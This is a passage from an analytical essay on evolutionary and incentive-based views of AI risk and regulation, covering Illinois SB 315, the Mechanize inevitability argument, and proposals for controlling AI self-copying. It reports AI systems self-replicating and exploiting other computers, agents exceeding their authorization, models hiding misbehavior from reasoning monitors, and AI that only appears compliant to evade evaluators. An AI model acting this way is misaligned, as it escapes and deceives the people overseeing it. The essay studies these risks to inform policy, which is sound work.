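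Müller and colleagues cite research on self-copying to address whether the danger is near. They report that in a study by Pan and colleagues, AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so, and that in a 2026 study by Air and colleagues, AI systems made unauthorized copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but claim that the ability makes a transition to uncontrolled evolution possible.

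That reading is reasonable, but copying alone is not enough for evolution. The copies must keep running after the experiment ends, which requires computers and electricity that nobody takes away. They must also meet Lewontin's conditions, which include variation, and perfect copies of a model's weights don't vary. An AI could supply the variation by retraining its copies or giving them new instructions.

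In several incidents in 2026, including the intrusion into Hugging Face that Lo and Zhao cite, agents acted beyond what people had authorized. A self-copying program could use the ability to break into another company's systems, but an agent can break in without leaving a lasting copy of itself.

Müller and colleagues also think that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, governments should prepare for the worst that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that this reasoning leaves out what people lose by giving up a technology, again using nuclear energy as an example. He is open to a narrower rule for irreversible catastrophes, so the two sides differ mainly on how likely such a catastrophe is.

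Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but too vague for a regulator to apply. They want measurable thresholds for deciding when an AI deployment has become evolvable enough to need special controls. They would assess both the model and the whole system in which it operates.

One such threshold could be the number of lasting copies that each copy leaves. Researchers could release a self-copying agent into a closed network, ask defenders to remove it, and count the copies each week. If each copy left fewer than one lasting copy on average, the population would be dying out. But the researchers would have to count each variant separately. In the example of the 1,000 copies, the total falls for 18 weeks before it starts to rise, and a defender who looked only at the total might have stopped removing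 copies by then.

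## The claim that AI development cannot be steered

Thresholds for self-copying AI would help only if people can still decide what gets built. The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, think people mostly can't. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil argue that AI able to replace human workers completely will arrive whatever anyone decides. They think the only real choice is whether to speed it up or wait for others to build it.

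The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize. Its founders stand to gain if engineers and investors believe them, and if governments conclude that regulation is pointless. Their interest doesn't refute the argument, but it is a good reason to check each step:

1. Inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before people had learned to grind lenses.
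2. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon makes the invention, and often several people do.
3. If a technology gives a quick and overwhelming advantage, attempts to prevent it fail.
4. AI that replaces workers will have such an advantage over AI that only assists them.
5. So companies and countries will eventually automate virtually all jobs.

### What simultaneous invention shows

In 1886, Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminum. On February 14, 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost the same telephone. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) took such coincidences to suggest that if we could replay history, much the same inventions might appear in much the same order. He compared this to biological evolution, as do Barnett and colleagues, who note that vertebrates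 and squid separately evolved eyes with a lens, an iris and a retina.

Simultaneous invention shows that the telephone did not depend on Bell, but it does not show that nobody could have prevented it. Suppose ten laboratories each have an independent 50 percent chance of making a discovery this year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9 percent. If one laboratory gives up, the chance is still 99.8 percent. But if a law makes the work harder and cuts all ten laboratories' chances to 5 percent each, the overall chance falls to 40 percent. Each laboratory is therefore right that its own withdrawal would change almost nothing, even though a decision affecting all ten could make the discovery much less likely.

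Useful inventions can also go undeveloped for years. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), the AI researcher Katja Grace points out that Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria. Nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

Barnett and colleagues argue that prevention fails, noting that Britain once banned the export of industrial machinery but smugglers took the designs abroad. Their main example is nuclear weapons, which several countries built despite international efforts to stop them. But only nine countries have them, and many others could have built them and didn't. The example is better evidence that somebody will obtain a decisive weapon than that everyone must.

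The founders use room cleaning to illustrate full automation. Someone has to run a vacuum cleaner in each room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. The example is persuasive where customers want only a clean room. But people still pay to watch human chess players, though computer programs beat all of them, so people can keep a job that machines do better if customers want a person to do it.

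### Determinism as a claim about selection

The essay defends a strong version of technological determinism, a family of views that stress how technology follows its own course and shapes society. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe observed that scholars mostly use the term to dismiss other people's claims. He set out to distinguish the claims the term covers so that people could judge each one separately.

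Some determinist claims are about where technology comes from, such as the claim that somebody else would have invented the telephone if Bell hadn't. Others are about what technology does to people. In *Water Above the Ocean*, the blogger keller, who accepts a good deal of determinism but criticizes the Mechanize essay, gives the example of rice. Rice needs irrigation, which somebody must pay for and control, so a society's crop can influence how people govern it. One can accept either kind of claim without the other, and both come in degrees. The historian Thomas Hughes, for instance, thought that people can shape a large technical system fairly easily while it is new, but less easily once many businesses and careers depend on it.

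Dafoe also proposed a mechanism, military-economic adaptationism, in which economic and military competition limits which technologies and institutions last. A king may keep his archers out of tradition, but a neighbor with cannon may then take his land. After enough wars, most of the remaining kingdoms will have cannon, even though nothing forced any particular king to buy them. This is a claim about selection, close to Waltz's account of competition among states. It can be restated in terms of incentives if kings see the danger and buy cannon to keep their thrones. If they don't see it, the restatement leaves out the conquests that eliminated kingdoms without cannon.

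Dafoe treated this mechanism as a special case of a broader theory of selection, which also allows for mild versions of constructivism, the view that people's interests and choices shape technology. He thought determinists and constructivists could each be right under certain conditions, especially at different scales. For example, a twenty-year delay hardly matters in a history of five centuries but lasts half of an engineer's career.

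For competition to make a technology unavoidable, some further conditions must hold:

- Rivals can conquer, bankrupt or outgrow those who refuse the technology.
- The technology brings a large advantage soon, and no substitute works nearly as well.
- Those who refuse it can't stop others from using it.

Suppose two countries start out equally rich, and one adopts a technology that the other refuses. The country that refuses it grows by 2 percent a year. If the technology raises the adopter's growth to 5 percent, the adopter's economy will be more than four times as large as the other's after fifty years. If it raises growth only to 2.1 percent, the adopter's economy will be about 5 percent larger, a gap the other country can probably tolerate.

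Barnett and colleagues accept the condition about substitutes, explaining that Americans could restrict nuclear power because they still had coal, oil and gas. Their argument is therefore narrower than their statement that the course of civilization is, to a first approximation, already fixed.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders brought matchlock muskets to the Japanese island of Tanegashima in 1543. According to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), the local lord bought two and had a swordsmith copy them. Guns played an important part in the civil wars that ended with the Tokugawa family ruling as shoguns from 1603. The shoguns then tightly restricted the making and owning of guns.

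In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English, argued that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than 200 years after 1637. Enomoto, writing on the history of Japanese gun control, notes that most accounts in English draw heavily on this book, while Japanese historians dismiss it. The blogger lupusyonderboy, in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, quotes the historian Peter Lorge's judgment that Perrin was "simply wrong". Gunsmiths kept supplying the shoguns but received far fewer orders. At the rate of orders for most of the eighteenth century, it would have taken more than 32 years to arm the 10,000 gunners whom the warlord Oda Nobunaga is said to have used in a single battle in 1575.

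Japan therefore kept its guns but limited how many there were and who could own them. This fits Dafoe's mechanism, because the civil wars were over and no foreign power was about to invade. The shoguns gave up little by having a small arsenal, and they kept weapons away from people who might rebel. Japan's rulers could no longer ignore foreign navies after American warships arrived in 1853, and they began buying modern weapons. By then the restrictions had lasted for more than two centuries, so it is hard to describe them as only a delay.

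In *Guns and Government* (1995), the historian Stephen Morillo compares Japan with Europe, where gunpowder weapons developed slowly over several hundred years. He concludes that stronger government, rather than the arrival of guns, was the main cause of the military revolutions in both places. If he is right, rulers who were already becoming stronger could fight their wars with guns and restrict the guns afterwards.

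### Human cloning and other technologies that people held back

Human cloning is a harder test because no single government controls it. Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Many governments then banned human cloning, though the US Congress debated a ban and did not pass one. Nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned child.

Barnett and colleagues concede that cloning appears to be "a genuine counterexample", but argue that it would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that only about one human generation has passed since it became feasible.

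The reply is plausible. A government that cloned its best physicist would wait about thirty years for the clone to grow up and train, and the clone might choose another career. Infertile couples have safer treatments. Demand for cloning is therefore low, so the case provides little evidence about whether people could refuse an AI system that starts earning money in its first month. But if researchers explain every successful ban afterwards by saying that the technology was too slow or too easy to replace, no ban could count against the theory. To test it, they would have to estimate how much advantage each technology offers before looking at which ones governments restricted.

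Grace thinks human cloning and genetic modification would make countries more competitive, yet countries have avoided both without an explicit agreement. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison. She also lists nuclear power, fracking and geoengineering among the technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons. By her account, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

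She is guessing at the economic value of these technologies, and many of her examples are delays or partial restrictions. Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay a technology. They deny only that people can do without it forever, so much of the disagreement is about whether delay matters. If engineers can speed up automation by joining Mechanize, they can also slow it by not joining. OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their own work in 2026.

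A delay can also change what eventually arrives. Luke Drago, co-founder of the company Workshop Labs, replies to Mechanize in *Technocalvinism* that people can develop some technologies before others. For example, a town certain to get a highway can still build footbridges before the traffic comes.

Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that the essay ignores the possibility that humanity could get better at coordinating. He grants that humanity coordinates poorly now but sees a trend toward more deliberate action. Even if he is right about the trend, coordination would have to improve before full automation arrives in order to influence it.

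### When building the technology can destroy the builder

The argument from competition assumes that whoever adopts a technology survives to enjoy the advantage. Grace shows how much depends on this with a game. Two countries each own things worth 10 and decide whether to build a technology that costs 1. A country that builds alone takes everything the other owns. But if either country builds, there is some chance of a disaster in which both lose everything. The table gives one country's average result:

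| Chance of disaster | It builds alone | Both build | Only its rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | −1 | −10 |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 |

If neither country builds, both get 0. When there is no danger, each should build regardless of what the other does. When disaster is certain, neither should ever build. When the chance of disaster is 50 percent, each should do what it expects the other to do, as in the stag hunt. With these payoffs, the same is true for any chance of disaster between 45 and 90 percent.

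Grace made up the payoffs, and real leaders may disagree about the danger. A leader who puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent will build, even if a rival who puts it at 60 percent would prefer that neither did. Selection can't correct leaders who underestimate the danger, because the disaster would destroy the careful country along with the reckless one.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

Even if AI will automate all jobs, it does not follow that anyone should help. In *The inevitability fetish*, the blogger jodi7768 separates three claims that enthusiasts conflate: that nobody can stop AI, that nobody should, and that everyone should build it as fast as possible. Few people conclude that they should hasten death just because nobody can stop it.

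Barnett and colleagues separately argue for hurrying because full automation would bring abundance and cures for disease. If they are right, they deserve credit for speeding up automation. But keller complains that they argue at length for inevitability and offer no evidence that the automated world would be good.

Someone who doubts that the result will be good may still take the job, reasoning that somebody else would do it otherwise. The philosopher Jonathan Glover analyzed this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), where he considered scientists who work on weapons. He thought that people accept the excuse too readily because they overlook side effects, such as how refusing might influence others.

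Suppose a researcher's work would do 1,000 units of harm. If she refuses, there is a 90 percent chance that her employer will find someone equally good, and otherwise the work won't happen. Her refusal then prevents 100 units of harm on average. Being easy to replace makes her effect smaller, but the effect would be zero only if a replacement were certain. Mechanize can't claim that its engineers' work makes no difference while it invites them to "accelerate the inevitable", because bringing automation forward would be a difference.

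Glover also considered harms too small to notice. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. The villagers are as hungry as they were the first week, but no bandit has made a noticeable difference to any of them. Glover held that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, equal to one stolen lunch. An engineer who makes a dangerous system available one day sooner can't escape responsibility merely because nobody would notice the difference.

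### Evolution, incentives and blame

Evolutionary language can leave out the people who made a decision, so that nobody has to excuse it. Daniel Miessler, in *There Is Only One Technology*, describes people as apes moving through a tree of possible technologies. He likes this picture because it "takes the guilt and blame out of the conversation". Similarly, "selection favored agents that deceive inspectors" leaves out whoever chose the agents. It can be restated as "the manager bought the agent because it deceived inspectors", which identifies the person responsible.

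But a manager can also use incentives as an excuse by saying that anyone in her position would have done the same. Hendrycks imagines leaders in a war who are certain to lose unless they give their AI weapons more autonomy, and who see a 10 percent chance of losing control of the weapons if they do. He thinks rational leaders might take the risk. This reasoning doesn't depend on evolution, but it excuses the leaders at least as well as Miessler's argument about apes excuses the makers of the iPhone.

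An incentive explanation makes the excuse easier to judge, because it includes what the person stood to lose. A clerk who would have lost his job has a better excuse than an executive who would have lost a bonus. The wartime leaders' excuse also covers only their choice during the war, not any earlier chance they had to negotiate limits on such weapons.

An explanation in terms of selection can also leave room for blame if it includes what people knew about the selection. A gardener whose weekly mowing has selected for short dandelions is hardly to blame for them until she learns that mowing has this effect. An experiment could test whether readers blame people less after reading evolutionary language. Researchers could describe the same case to two groups, using selection for one and incentives for the other, and ask each group how much it blames the manager.

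### Hendrycks against welcoming AI as humanity's heir

Hendrycks uses evolutionary language to urge people to act. He is alarmed that some influential people in technology think it natural, or even desirable, for AI to take over from humans. He cites Max Tegmark's account of a debate in which Google co-founder Larry Page called digital life the desirable next step in cosmic evolution. He also quotes the AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who says that humans won't remain "the crown of creation" and that this is okay. Hendrycks thinks many people with such views confuse evolution with progress.

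He replies that evolution has given people an appetite for sugar and fat that makes many of them ill, and a tendency to distrust outsiders. It has also produced arms races in which animals evolve claws and shells, often without ending up better off than their ancestors. AI systems that kept evolving might fight one another endlessly, so even someone who cared only about AI would have a reason to restrain their evolution.

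Hendrycks also responds to people who hope that AI will settle the universe. He estimates that they would lose a few galaxies a year at worst by slowing down. Suppose AI could eventually reach a billion galaxies, and each year of delay puts five of them out of reach. Ten years of caution would lose 50 galaxies, while reducing the risk of losing everything by one percentage point would save ten million on average.

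Hendrycks and the founders of Mechanize start from much the same premise, that companies and countries that refuse AI will fall behind. The founders conclude that people should hurry, while Hendrycks concludes that people who understand the competitive pressure can "escape and thwart Darwinian logic". He asks companies and nations to cooperate to remove that pressure. Neither conclusion follows from the premise alone. The founders also need evidence that full automation would be good for people, and Hendrycks needs evidence that rivals would keep an agreement to slow down.

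## Laws and proposals that change which AI spreads or what developers gain

A law, unlike a voluntary pause, can hold rival developers to the same rules even if they don't trust one another. In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had already proposed a more sweeping measure in *Evolvable AI*, keeping the reproduction of AI systems under complete central control. The Illinois law changes what developers gain or lose by taking risks, while central control would directly determine which systems get copied. Both measures make sense in Darwinian terms and in terms of competition and incentives, but the two descriptions draw attention to different problems.

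### Who must do what in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Government agencies are exempt.

The Act is about catastrophic risks. These are incidents in which a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model might do so by giving expert help with a biological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping its developer's control. A large developer must:

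- File a yearly disclosure statement with the state from January 1, 2027, naming its main owners and its contacts.
- Publish a safety framework from January 1, 2028, and comply with it.
- Summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk whenever it releases a new frontier model.
- Report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
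- Hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check that it is following the rules on frameworks and reports.

The auditor can read the unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that California and New York, which have similar laws, don't require audits.

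A first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million, and each later one up to $3 million. Failing to file the disclosure statement costs $1,000 a day. Developers also pay for the audits and for the state's costs in running the scheme. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the larger penalties, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the Act gives private citizens no right to sue.

Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, compared it in the Daily Herald to the safeguards that governments built for cars, electricity and air travel. The comparison with air travel is only partly right, because airlines can read published investigations of one another's crashes, while Illinois will keep incident reports confidential and publish only anonymized, combined information about them once a year. A developer may therefore learn how many incidents its rivals had without learning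 how to prevent similar ones.

### Short promises and easygoing auditors

Suppose a developer can release a model a month early by skipping a safety test it has promised to run, and the extra month earns it $20 million. If this is its first violation, it will be at least $19 million ahead even if the state is certain to catch it, so the penalty alone can't deter it. The published audit report might deter it if customers would read the report and leave, or if people harmed by the model could use it as evidence in a lawsuit under some other law.

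Restating this in terms of selection adds nothing, because both versions predict a small effect and support a larger fine. In the selection version, the fine leaves the developer with less money to run and improve its models, so they spread slightly less.

The two descriptions differ more on how the audits will change the frameworks. The Act lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, but developers decide how much to promise on each, and they can be fined for breaking those promises. If a developer makes 20 precise promises and has a 5 percent chance of breaking each one in a given year, it has a 64 percent chance of breaking at least one. With five promises, the chance is 23 percent.

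An economist would expect company lawyers to notice this and promise less. Frameworks could also become vaguer without anyone planning it, because companies that happened to write short frameworks would get cleaner audits and newcomers would copy their frameworks. In both cases, the remedy would be for the state to set some minimum tests itself.

The same thing could happen to auditors. The ban on paying for good results still lets a developer choose which auditor to hire next year. Even if every auditor is honest, some will be stricter than others, and the more lenient ones may keep more clients. After a few years, most audits would be lenient, even though no auditor had changed an opinion to please a client.

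A remedy for this has worked in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so the improvement may not be due to random assignment alone. Illinois could still try it without changing what auditors look for.

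Incident reports have a similar weakness. The 72 hours begin when a developer has learned enough to believe an incident has occurred. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. A developer that monitors its models closely will find more of these incidents to report than one that hardly monitors them. If customers or officials treat a short list of incidents as a sign of safety, they will reward the developer that monitors less.

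Thinking in terms of selection also helps readers notice what the law leaves out. Audits for catastrophic risk won't slow the spread of a model that flatters its users or quietly cuts corners. A company with $400 million in revenue must report incidents but avoids the audit, even if its model is as powerful as any other. If audits delay other companies' releases, such companies may gain customers without having planned to exploit the threshold. An explanation based on incentives is more useful for spotting companies that deliberately stay below a threshold, for example by training a model with slightly less computing power than the law covers.

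### Larger fines and liability

The European Union's AI Act changes incentives more directly, because the maximum fine depends on the company's revenue. The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If skipping a test would earn that company €20 million, a chance of detection above about 3.3 percent would make skipping it unprofitable on average, provided the Commission imposed the maximum fine.

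Under liability, a developer pays the people it harms instead of paying the state, and the amount depends on the damage. Liability works better than audits for traits that nobody thought to measure, because an auditor has to know what to check, while an injured person only has to notice the injury and trace it to the model. If developers must pay even for faults they didn't know about, they have a reason to look for them.

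Injuries may be hard to trace, though, and some harms are spread so thinly that nobody will sue. If a chatbot takes a user's side in a quarrel with a relative and the user never apologizes, the relative will probably never find out why. Liability is also weak against the largest disasters, because a developer can't pay more than it owns. Requiring developers to buy insurance could reduce this problem.

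SB 315 leaves liability under other laws unchanged, but another bill in the Illinois General Assembly, SB 3444, would weaken it. SB 3444 would protect developers from liability for critical harms they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, on conditions that include publishing a safety and security protocol. A careless developer could meet that condition with a document and then lose much of its financial reason to look for unknown faults. Describing the bill in terms of incentives is more useful here than describing it in Darwinian terms, because it makes clear who would stop paying for harms and who would bear the loss instead.

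### Central control of copying

An authority that wanted complete central control over AI reproduction would first have to decide what counts as reproduction. A cloud service starts extra copies of a model whenever many people use it at once, and the service would stop working if an official had to approve each copy. The authority could approve versions instead, but an agent can change a great deal without any change to the underlying model. Rana and Singh cite a 2026 experiment in which an agent revised its own instructions, skills and memory while it was running.

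They propose checking whether an agent and the software around it have five properties:

1. It can copy itself or start new instances.
2. Something persists from one instance to the next, such as memories, instructions or code.
3. It can vary, for example by rewriting itself or merging with another model.
4. Something favors some variants over others, such as test scores, sales or success at avoiding removal.
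5. It can reach the outside world through a browser, rented computers or robots.

Where the danger is high, Rana and Singh want developers to keep records of each system's ancestry, including its instructions, memories and tools. Every variant would carry a digital signature that the developer could revoke. Agents would not be allowed to rent computing power on their own or deploy themselves without supervision, and developers would have to test whether they can still shut an agent down in unfamiliar conditions. These rules would make central control more practical, but complete control would also require every owner of a suitable computer to refuse unsigned versions. Every country with enough computers would have to agree to this, and nobody can recall models such as DeepSeek-R1 that people have already downloaded.

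The proposal would replace blind selection with domestication or, in terms of incentives, make unauthorized copying so difficult or costly that nobody would attempt it. These two descriptions help with different questions when compliance is incomplete. Suppose the authority withdraws a version with 10,000 copies, and the owners of 99 percent of the computers comply. If the other 100 copies double every month, there will be 12,800 after seven months, more than before the withdrawal. The selection description explains why the last 1 percent matters, even though 99 percent compliance might look like a success. The incentive description helps in finding out why the remaining owners refused and whether a fine or a payment would persuade them.

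Complete control over AI would also be dangerous. Hendrycks warns that a repressive regime in control of advanced AI could build its own values into the AI's objectives and use it to watch the public, making the regime's power almost impossible to undo. This would result from deliberate choices rather than blind selection. An authority that decides which AI can exist has a strong incentive to protect that power, so citizens would need a way to inspect the authority and replace its leaders.

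Müller and colleagues defend early regulation by citing the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. This is a good answer to demands for proof before acting, but it applies only to measures that are worth their cost, and complete central control might be very expensive. Signed versions and a ban on agents that rent their own computers would probably cost much less and could come first.

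### Penalties that are too weak or too strong

Whoever controls copying also has to judge which systems deserve to be copied, and will sometimes be wrong. Lo and Zhao studied what happens when people restrict the copying of AI that they judge to be self-directed. They compared four heritable kinds of AI:

- Self-directed AI, which pays no cost to help people but usually receives the penalty.
- Compliant AI, which really helps people at some cost but sometimes receives the penalty by mistake.
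- AI that only appears compliant, which pays a different cost and avoids the penalty.
- AI that copies itself outside human control, which also pays a cost and avoids the penalty.

In this example, helping people uses 10 percent of a copy's resources, appearing to help uses 15 percent, and escaping control uses 20 percent. Evaluators misjudge self-directed and compliant copies 10 percent of the time. The penalty is the share of successors a copy loses when evaluators judge it self-directed. The table shows how many successors each kind of copy leaves, on a scale where an unrestricted self-directed copy would leave 1.

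| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Appears compliant | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

At 10 percent the penalty is too weak, and self-directed AI spreads fastest. At 30 percent compliant AI does best. At 90 percent mistaken penalties hurt compliant AI so much that AI which only appears compliant overtakes it. If *c* is the cost of helping, *d* is the cheaper of the two costs of avoiding the penalty, and *ε* is the evaluators' error rate, compliance does best when the penalty is between these limits:

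*c* ÷ (1 − 2*ε* + *cε*) and (*d* − *c*) ÷ (*ε*(1 − *c*))

Here the limits are about 12 and 56 percent. If evaluators halved their error rate to 5 percent, the upper limit would rise above 100 percent, so no penalty would be too strong. If they were wrong 30 percent of the time, the lower limit, 23 percent, would exceed the upper limit, 19 percent, so no penalty would work. No penalty would work either if appearing to help were easier than helping. More accurate evaluation can therefore do more good than harsher punishment. Following Harris's advice to allocate computing power by objective criteria might reduce the errors, if the criteria measure what people really want.

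Economists who study law enforcement make much the same prediction about companies. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), Gary Becker argued that offenders respond to both the chance and the size of a penalty. In *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (1990), Arun Malik added that offenders can spend money to avoid detection, so the highest possible fine may not be the best one.

Suppose obeying a rule costs a company 10, hiding a violation costs 15, and inspectors are wrong 10 percent of the time. With a fine of *F*, obeying costs 10 + 0.1*F* on average, violating the rule openly costs 0.9*F*, and hiding the violation still costs 15. Obeying is cheapest only if the fine is between 12.5 and 50. Below 12.5 the company will break the rule openly, and above 50 it will hide the violation.

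The translation is almost exact, and Lo and Zhao compare their result to Goodhart's law. But the company in the economic version has to understand its choices, while in the model, AI that appears compliant can spread without intending to deceive anyone. An inspector who looks only for a motive could miss that AI. The economic version also raises questions that the model mostly leaves aside, such as whether inspectors have the money and the will to impose the penalties.

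As evidence that too much pressure can backfire, Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalized reasoning models for misbehavior visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehavior instead of stopping it. This supports the upper limit in general, but it doesn't show where that limit is for fines on companies. Lo and Zhao also assume that appearing compliant always works and costs the same however close the inspection. Better inspections should make it more expensive and less reliable.

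### When the restrictions end

Even a well-chosen penalty may work only temporarily. Lo and Zhao show that once people stop restricting copying, the AI population moves toward whatever the new conditions favor, regardless of what the penalty achieved before.

Suppose aligned copies outnumber self-directed ones by 99 to 1 when the restrictions end. Helping people uses 5 percent of a copy's resources, failures are very rare, and people no longer treat the two kinds differently. The ratio of aligned to self-directed copies then falls by 5 percent in each training cycle. Aligned copies make up about 88 percent of the population after 50 cycles, which Lo and Zhao count as one human generation, and about 37 percent after 100.

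Similarly, a company that installed a chimney filter only to avoid fines might switch it off the morning after the fines ended. The share of aligned AI could fall more slowly, remaining high for years before the decline became obvious. In some of Lo and Zhao's simulations, where the new conditions still favored some alignment but less than before, the population typically took between 600 and 2,200 training cycles to approach its new level. Officials who checked soon after lifting the restrictions could wrongly conclude that they had never needed them.

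Selection can produce this result only if some self-directed AI survives the restrictions or appears afterwards. People can also prevent the decline by continuing to reward AI that helps them, just as an economist who wanted companies to keep their filters on would recommend rewarding them for it.

### Hendrycks's three recommendations

Hendrycks recommends more research on AI safety, withholding rights from AI for decades, and cooperation among the companies and countries that develop AI. Some of these proposals depend on his Darwinian premises more than others.

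The case for safety research hardly depends on competition. A developer has reason to study why the AI in the boat-racing game circled for points even if that AI never competes with another. Hendrycks also discusses an automated "moral parliament", in which an AI simulates delegates for different moral theories and follows the result of their negotiations. If people think there is a 40 percent chance that one theory is right, it gets 40 percent of the delegates. The design addresses people's uncertainty about morality, which would exist without any competition.

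Hendrycks's premises matter more for whether the results of such research would last. He imagines AI that can edit its own code, and therefore its own values. In his scenario, AI that valued anything besides its own spread would eventually lose all influence to AI that valued only its own spread. If he is right, researchers need to find values that survive competition as well as ways to install them. Lo and Zhao's result about lifting restrictions partly supports this worry, but in their model people can maintain alignment by rewarding it. Hendrycks's scenario includes no such reward.

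Some reasons for withholding rights also don't depend on Darwinian arguments. If a town with 50,000 voters gave every copy of an AI a vote, a company could win an election by running 50,001 copies. A right not to be deleted is more closely connected with selection, because it would take away people's main way of removing bad variants. Hendrycks expects people who rely on AI companions to resist turning them off even when they become dangerous, so the most lovable AI might win this protection rather than the most deserving. This could happen without any company designing its AI to win rights.

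Other rights would not help AI to spread. A rule against making AI suffer, for example, would give it no votes and no protection from deletion. Neither selection nor incentives can show whether AI can suffer, but if it can, withholding every right for decades could do great harm. The Darwinian argument supports caution about rights that affect copying, deletion and power, but it doesn't show how long that caution should last.

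The case for cooperation follows from the multipolar trap, which doesn't require natural selection. To judge whether an agreement would hold, negotiators need to know what each party would gain by signing or by cheating, and who would pay for inspections.

Selection can also favor developers that never sign an agreement to limit themselves. Suppose nine of ten equally large developers accept limits that slow their growth to 30 percent a year, while the tenth grows by 50 percent. After ten years, the tenth developer's share of the industry will have risen from 10 percent to about 32 percent, even if the other nine all keep to the agreement. The members could slow this by denying outsiders access to their customers. Illinois does something similar on a small scale, because a large developer that wants to deploy a frontier model there must file a disclosure statement even if its offices are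 elsewhere.
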